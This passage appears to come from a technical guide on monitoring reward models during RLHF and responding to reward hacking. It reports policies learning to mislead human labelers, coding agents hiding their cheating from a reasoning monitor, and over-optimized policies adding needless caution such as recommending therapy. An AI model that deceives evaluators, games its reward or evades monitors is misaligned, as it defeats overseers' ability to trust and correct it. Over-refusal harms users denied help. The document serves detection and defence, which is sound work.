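All of these experiments compare different reward models, or different versions of one, using accuracy measured on a fixed set of responses. A monitor instead follows a single reward model as the policy changes. If that reward model is frozen, much of what made accuracy misleading in the comparisons stays constant, including lineage, training data and type of output, so these factors can't explain a change in its accuracy. A fall from 75% to 65% during a run may well be more informative than a 10-point difference between two reward models. This argument is based on the monitor's design, and these studies don't test it.

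They do give reasons to distrust a high starting accuracy. A reward model with 80% accuracy at step 0 may still have a rare error at the top of its score range, too little spread in its scores, or poor reasons for its verdicts. The calculation at the start of this section also applies at every later checkpoint, because steady accuracy rules out only errors common enough to appear in the batch. This is why it is worth labelling a separate batch of the policy's highest-scoring responses.

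The checkpoint result of Raychev and colleagues applies directly to runs in which the team retrains the reward model. A new version may score higher on the anchor set and still be a worse reward. Before adopting it, the team could briefly train the policy against each version and have independent labelers compare the results. This takes more work than scoring an anchor set, but it measures the quality of the policies each version produces.

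Raychev and colleagues collected almost all the data needed to test a monitor of judge accuracy. Their judges compared pairs of the policy's own stories throughout training, and Gold rated stories from the same policies. They tried to calculate how often a judge and Gold agreed on individual policy stories, but the stored records didn't uniquely identify the prompt and response, so they rightly left the figures out. Saving an identifier with every response and verdict would let others reconstruct accuracy curves from similar runs with little extra effort.

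### Errors shared with the labelers

In the cases above, the labels were correct but accuracy was too coarse a measure to reveal the exploitation. Accuracy can also stay high when the labels are wrong, because the policy has learned to persuade the people who supply them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes the best-known experiment on this problem, in which people had 3 to 10 minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, they judged the policy's answers correct more often, although its accuracy had not improved. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Ordinary optimization for approval produced this effect, without any training to deceive. The models are now old and the evaluators had limited time, so the size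 of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to careful experts.

A reward model's accuracy against human labels can stay constant while its accuracy against the correct answers falls. Suppose each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and labelers pick the correct one 85% of the time before training. Later, the policy's wrong answers become so persuasive that labelers pick the correct one only 60% of the time. If the reward model matches the labelers' choices 80% of the time throughout, both when they are right and when they are wrong, a monitor that uses their labels will record a steady 80% accuracy. Measured against an answer key, accuracy falls from 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 71%, to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%.

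The gap between the two figures grows from 9 points to 24. A team can check for this kind of growth using prompts with checkable answers and labelers who judge the responses without seeing the answer key. Plotting the reward model's accuracy over training, measured once against the key and once against the labelers' judgments, will show whether the labelers are becoming easier to fool.

Style can cause a milder version of the problem. Frick and colleagues recalculated their policies' ratings to remove the effect of features such as formatting on people's votes. Accuracy on human preferences then predicted the ratings slightly less well, while accuracy on pairs whose answers can be checked for correctness predicted them as well as before. Some of the apparent success of human-preference accuracy may therefore arise because reward models give higher scores to the same style that voters prefer.

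Replacing people with a model doesn't guarantee independence. The safety judges, for example, missed the same harmful responses. In the story-writing experiments, Gold was an answer-only model from the same family as the judges it rated. Raychev and colleagues say that Gold and the answer-only judges may fall back on similar preferences when the policy's stories become unusual, which could account for part of the answer-only judges' advantage. They suggest comparing Gold with its own untrained parent model on early and late stories, but have not done so.

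Even careful and independent labelers miss some flaws because the flaws are visible only across prompts. In one of the answer-only runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. Someone who compares two stories written for one prompt may think the line is good, and if both stories contain it, it can't affect which one they choose. Counting repeated openings and phrases in each batch requires no labels and would reveal this kind of collapse, which might not show up in an accuracy curve at all.

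## Confirming an alarm and responding to it

An alarm means that measured accuracy has probably fallen, but the cause could be anything from a scoring bug to policy exploitation. A team should start with the quickest checks. Looking for a software fault takes minutes and reading comparisons takes an afternoon, while new human labels can take days. Training can continue during the early checks if the team saves every checkpoint it might want to return to.

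### Ruling out faults

The first step is to rescore a few hundred stored responses with the frozen reward model. If the scores have changed by more than rounding error, the scoring software is at fault and the alarm may be false.

Matching scores on the stored responses don't completely rule out a bug in the scoring code, because those responses may be shorter than what the policy writes now. If the code cuts inputs off at 1,024 tokens, long new responses lose their endings while the old ones score as before. The team should count how many new inputs reach the limit.

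The next check is whether all the labels follow the same convention. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) used two opposite ones. Crowdworkers who asked for help chose the better response, while those who tried to provoke harmful behaviour chose the worse one. Suppose a reward model is 75% accurate on both kinds of data, and a fifth of a batch comes from the second group. If the code doesn't reverse the second group's labels, measured accuracy is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%, and the reward model appears to have lost 10 percentage points of accuracy.

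Instructions can also confuse people. In early trials, some of Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers struggled to pick the less harmful response while trying to provoke harm, and made mistakes. After an alarm, a team should check whether the labelers, their instructions or the judge model have changed. The old comparisons repeated in each batch will help reveal a change in labeling.

Finally, the team should check the mix of comparisons, using the fixed-weight average to correct for difficulty and examining each prompt type separately. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness data, the models scored far below chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa. A reward model with such a weakness will seem to deteriorate whenever the share of unfamiliar prompts rises.

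Better responses can also lower accuracy, because they are harder to tell apart. One reward model trained by Bai and colleagues was 74% accurate on responses from their initial models, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on responses from RLHF policies, although it had trained on all three kinds of data.

### Reading the worst errors

If the alarm still stands after these checks, someone should sort the reward model's mistakes by score margin and read the 50 or so with the largest margins. They should look for features that the overrated responses share, such as length, flattery, formatting or needless warnings. Over-optimized responses are often easy to recognize. In one example from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025), the response to a question about weird Christmas traditions lists three and then wishes the reader a happy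 holiday several times. Another response, to a question about the right soil for a cactus, ends by explaining how to move a succulent outdoors.

A feature common among the errors may be just as common among the reward model's correct rankings, so the team needs a comparison group. Suppose the response with the higher score is the longer one in 48 of 60 confident errors and in only 33 of 60 correct rankings with similar margins. The difference, 80% against 55%, is about three standard errors. If the team tried ten features before finding this one, it should check the result on the next batch.

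Looking at scores by type of prompt also helps, and requires no new labels. At one stage, many of Bai and colleagues' policies responded to anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When they plotted the scores separately, the policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of those in the labelled data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

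### A second reward model

A second reward model that the policy isn't training against can show whether a gain in reward is specific to the first model. Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the experiment described earlier, using reward models trained on separate halves of their data. They repeated it with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust.

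The two models' scores are comparable when each model's gain is measured in standard deviations. This gain is the model's average score for the current policy minus its average for the starting policy, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for the starting policy.

Some gap between the policy's gains on the two models is normal. Suppose that half the variance in each model's scores comes from true quality, 30% from errors that both models share and 20% from the model's own errors, all independent and normally distributed. For every point that the policy gains on the first model, it will gain 0.8 points on the second and 0.5 in true quality. The gap therefore grows even while quality is rising. A drop in the ratio of the second model's gain to the first's is a better warning sign, especially if the second model's score levels off or falls.

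The example also shows the weakness of this test. The second model estimates the policy's gain at 0.8 when the real gain is 0.5, because it shares some of the first model's errors. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Using a different base model and different labelers should reduce the shared errors.

The team has to set aside data for the second reward model before the run, because two models trained on the same comparisons will share more errors. Splitting the data in half leaves each model with fewer examples, which usually lowers accuracy, so a team with few labels might prefer to give the second model a smaller share.

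### Ensemble disagreement

With several reward models, a team can measure disagreement on individual comparisons. It puts the scores on a common scale, computes each model's margin between the two responses, and takes the standard deviation across models. If three models give margins of 5, 0.5 and −2, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Disagreement this large makes the comparison worth a human label, so the measure is useful for deciding where to spend a small labelling budget.

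Low disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting them, since one exploit can earn high scores from all of them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it.

Some teams build the ensemble into the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward, and using the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. This can make exploitation less likely, but it also trains the policy to avoid disagreement, so the ensemble is no longer an independent check.

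### KL divergence and response length

Most teams already log KL divergence and average response length. A bend in either curve can help show when behaviour changed and which checkpoints to examine.

KL by itself is a poor detector of exploitation, because a harmful change may add very little to it. If 5% of the starting policy's responses flatter the user, the policy can shift to flattering in every response while adding only ln 20, or about 3 nats, of KL. Bai and colleagues' policies typically stayed below 100 nats, and in a run where KL reaches tens of nats, an extra 3 would be easy to miss.

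Response length is a more useful signal when the team estimates how much of the reward increase it explains. Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, each extra 100 tokens is associated with a 0.4-point higher score. If the average response has grown by 150 tokens and the average reward has risen by 1.0 point, length may account for 0.6 points of the increase. This calculation doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so someone still has to read the longer responses.

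*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a measurement called energy loss, which tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. In the experiments the survey cites, these activations shrank sharply as exploitation set in. The suggested explanation is that the policy had begun to ignore the prompt and write to a high-scoring template. Measuring energy loss takes little extra compute, but it would probably miss an exploit that still depends on the prompt, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes.

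### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Miao and colleagues look for exploitation inside a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the score from that vector alone. Training penalizes information in the vector that doesn't help predict preferences.

Their earlier conference paper introduced the Cluster Separation Index. The index groups the policy's responses by their vectors, measures the distance from each group's centre to the nearest response of the starting policy, and adds up these distances, weighted by group size. A rising index means the policy is producing responses unlike the starting policy's, but the index has no natural alarm threshold.

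The 2025 paper replaces the index with the Mahalanobis outlier probability, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors for the starting policy's responses.
2. For each new response with vector s, calculate d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This is the squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how much the old responses vary in each direction.
3. Flag the response if a distance this large would occur less than 1% of the time among the old responses. If their vectors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which supplies the cut-off.
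4. Report the share of responses flagged.

With 128 dimensions, the average d² for the starting policy is 128 and the cut-off is about 168. About 1% of responses should exceed the cut-off before training.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reward models, the share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploits were mostly outliers. In a test with Llama 2 7B, they used the measure to decide when to stop training against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy much better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. The test compared finished policies, so it doesn't measure lead time.

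GPT-4 looked only for severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, so the experiments don't show that flattery or persuasive errors appear as outliers. Harmless changes can also set off the detector. If the variance in every dimension rose by 15%, about 13% of responses would exceed the cut-off instead of 1%, even if none was an exploit.

The method depends on InfoRM's representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploits. A team can still use the detector without changing its reward by training an InfoRM on the same comparisons and using it only to examine responses. This requires one extra reward model but no new labels.

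### Stress tests and harmless edits

If the team suspects a particular feature, it can edit the feature out and check how the score changes. Wang and colleagues' survey describes Evaluator Stress Tests, a method that makes controlled edits to the policy's outputs during training. Some edits change only the formatting, while others damage the content. If the score changes a lot when the formatting is edited but only a little when the content is damaged, recent gains in reward are suspect.

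*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows how easily such edits can reverse a reward model's choice. The study began with comparisons that four reward models ranked correctly. A search procedure found the words that most affected the score, GPT-4o rewrote them without changing the meaning, and the process repeated up to 15 times. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, this reversed 41% of the correct choices made by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, one of the best performers on a standard benchmark, and 53% of those made by Beaver, a safety-trained model.

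These results come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording changes a preference. A second test added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, which reversed 36% of Skywork's choices. The study treats these additions as preserving meaning, but a person might reasonably mark down an answer that warns it may be harmful.

The study also trained a classifier to detect the edited comparisons from the reward model's internal features. The classifier was 94.6% accurate on paraphrases by GPT-4o but only 72.5% on paraphrases by Claude, so part of what it had learned was specific to one rewriter. The study suggests testing the classifier during reinforcement learning, which nobody has done yet.

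After an alarm, a simple test is to have a separate model rewrite responses from the starting and current policies in the same plain style, then compare their reward-model scores before and after rewriting. If the current policy scores 2.0 points higher than the starting policy before rewriting but only 0.5 points higher afterwards, about three quarters of its gain depended on wording or presentation. The team should check a sample of rewrites by hand, since the rewriting model may remove useful content or add a style that the reward model scores highly.

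Stress tests reveal only the weaknesses someone thinks to test. They also need fresh responses at each checkpoint. A given edit to a stored response changes a frozen reward model's score by the same amount throughout the run, so repeating the test on stored responses can't show whether the policy has begun to exploit a weakness.

### Reading agreement and conflict

No study has measured how well these signals work together with held-out accuracy, so the readings below rest on how each measure works.

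| Held-out accuracy | Other signals | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Second reward model's score levels off or falls; outliers increase | Exploitation of the training reward model | Pause and get human labels |
| Falls | All steady | Label fault, harder comparisons, or an error that all the reward models share | Recheck the labels, then get human labels |
| Steady | Second reward model's score levels off or falls | An exploit too rare to affect accuracy, or one that also fools the labelers | Label the highest-scoring responses with a different group of people |
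| Steady | Only KL, length or outliers rise | The policy has changed, perhaps for the better | Read a sample and continue |

When the signals conflict, the team should use human labels or checkable answers to resolve the conflict. Agreement among several reward models adds little evidence if they were all trained on the same labels. Labels are most informative on comparisons where the training reward model and the second one disagree, but the team should also label a random sample, because accuracy on disputed comparisons alone will be low even in a healthy run.

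### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Once the team has confirmed exploitation, it should stop training against the same reward model and find the best earlier policy. This may not be the last checkpoint before the alarm, because alarms can come late. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in a run and converted the results to Elo ratings. At the $1.50 per rating assumed earlier, comparing five checkpoints with the starting policy on 200 prompts each would cost $1,500. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to avoid a bad checkpoint but not to choose between two similar ones.

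Reverting to an earlier checkpoint is quick and keeps the improvement made up to that point. But it doesn't repair the reward model, so the policy will probably learn the exploit again if training resumes with the same settings. Reverting is enough on its own only if the earlier policy is good enough to use.

### Strengthening the KL penalty

A stronger KL penalty is also easy to apply. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and gave no better result at a given KL. Some runs already have almost no penalty. Bai and colleagues multiplied KL by 0.001, so at 100 nats the penalty was only 0.1. When two responses' scores differ by that much, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time.

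The results of Miao and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a KL penalty depends on the type of prompt. They used GPT-4 to compare policies trained with and without the penalty to the same InfoRM policy, but published no direct comparisons between the two. On harmlessness prompts, where exploitation was worst, the penalty greatly improved results for all four language models. With Llama 2 7B, for example, the InfoRM policy won 63.6% of comparisons and lost 7.6% against the policy trained without the penalty, but won 34.9% and lost 28.4% against the one trained with it. On helpfulness prompts, the penalty helped two language models and hurt the other two. A team that has traced an exploit to one type of prompt could therefore try strengthening the penalty only for those prompts.

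Miao and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on distance in InfoRM's representation. This generally produced better policies, and outliers remained rare. But a policy trained to avoid outliers will produce few of them whether or not it has found another exploit, so the outlier count can't confirm that the penalty worked. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a related problem with coding agents. When training penalized the agents for reasoning that a monitor recognized as cheating, they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. At least one monitoring signal should therefore stay out of the training objective.

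### Relabelling and retraining

Fresh labels address the cause most directly, because they train the reward model on the responses the policy now produces. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies, added the results to the existing data, trained new reward models, and then trained new policies against those models.

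A controlled experiment tested whether fresh data or just more data made the difference. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models, and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 each from the initial models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. With all other settings equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the second reward model. This is good evidence that the choice of responses to label matters, although the experiment didn't measure recovery from a confirmed exploit.

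Retraining didn't end over-optimization either. Even in the runs with fresh data, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward models' predictions. Wang and colleagues' survey cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated updates reduced over-optimization only with certain methods for updating the reward model and transferring data between rounds.

Meta used weekly labelling to develop five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. It warns in its paper that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on responses from the latest version. But when Meta selected training responses for the third version only from the second version's outputs, the model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions.

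The main cost is labelling. At $1.50 each, 15,000 new comparisons would cost $22,500, before the computing cost of a new reward model and another policy run. A smaller batch may be enough to correct a single obvious exploit, but the team should check how much the batch influences the new reward model. If 1,000 new comparisons are added to 44,000 old ones, they make up only 2.2% of the data, so the team may need to give them more weight.

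Fresh data can also be too uniform. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several snapshots at once. After an exploit, the team should include earlier checkpoints that still write ordinary responses, so that the reward model can learn from the labels that people prefer ordinary responses.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

If new labels are too slow or expensive to collect, a team can retrain the reward model on old comparisons using the importance weights described earlier, as Ackermann and colleagues did. The team then continues training the policy against the corrected reward model and can repeat the process. In experiments on summarization and chatbot data, this method produced better policies than ordinary RLHF.

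This method saves labels but takes computing time to retrain the reward model and calculate the probability of every old response. It also can't teach the reward model about an exploit that never appears in the old data. Because Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights until they were almost equal, a team that tries the method should also retrain once with equal weights to see how much of any gain comes from the reweighting.

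DIAL, a method by David Wu and Sanjiban Choudhury, uses labelled comparisons from one setting and unlabelled responses from another. It trains the reward model to predict the known labels while making its internal representations of the two sets hard to tell apart. DIAL raised accuracy by a few points in tests such as transferring a reward model from English to other languages. In a training run, the unlabelled responses would come from the current policy. Because no label marks an exploit as bad, the method may treat it as a superficial difference and match it with good responses.

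*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes, without waiting for new labels. But the same response may then receive different scores at different steps, so the team must rescore the anchor set throughout the run. The policy's states also aren't evidence of what people prefer, and adaptation alone can't correct an error that the labels never revealed.

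Once an exploit is confirmed, the safest response is usually to return to a good checkpoint, label fresh comparisons that include the exploit, and retrain. Reweighting and adaptation are better when accuracy is declining gradually and the old data still resemble the policy's responses. A stronger KL penalty can limit the damage while the team waits for labels.

### Resetting the monitor

After any change to the reward model, the team should score the anchor set and the latest fresh comparisons with both the old and new versions, leaving out any comparison that either version was trained on. If accuracy on the fresh comparisons hasn't improved, the change has not fixed the problem that caused the alarm.

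Good accuracy on older data doesn't guarantee that the new reward model will be harder to exploit. With Qwen2.5 7B, Miao and colleagues' InfoRM was 74.4% accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, about the same as an ordinary reward model (74.7%). Yet the policy trained with InfoRM won 71.1% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13.4%. The short trial runs suggested earlier are a better test.

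The team then needs a new baseline for each difficulty stratum, measured on responses from the policy that will resume training, and should keep the old baselines on record. Suppose accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 90% to 80% and retraining raises it to 84%. If the team keeps only the new 84% baseline, the monitor will not show that accuracy is still 6 points below its original level.

Alarm thresholds also need adjusting, because every restart creates another chance of a false alarm. The earlier example used four strata and a threshold of 80 to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the run. If the team expects to use five reward models in succession, the threshold should be 4 × 5/0.05, or 400. Detecting a fall to 80% in that example would then take only about 85 more comparisons. Limits on score margins also need recalculating, since the new model may use a different scale.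 An outlier detector's mean and covariance need recalculating too if the team retrains the InfoRM that supplies them.

Finally, the team must keep some of the new labels out of retraining. It could reserve 1,000 from a batch of 15,000, again split by prompt. Examples of the exploit that caused the alarm should go into the anchor set as a separate block.
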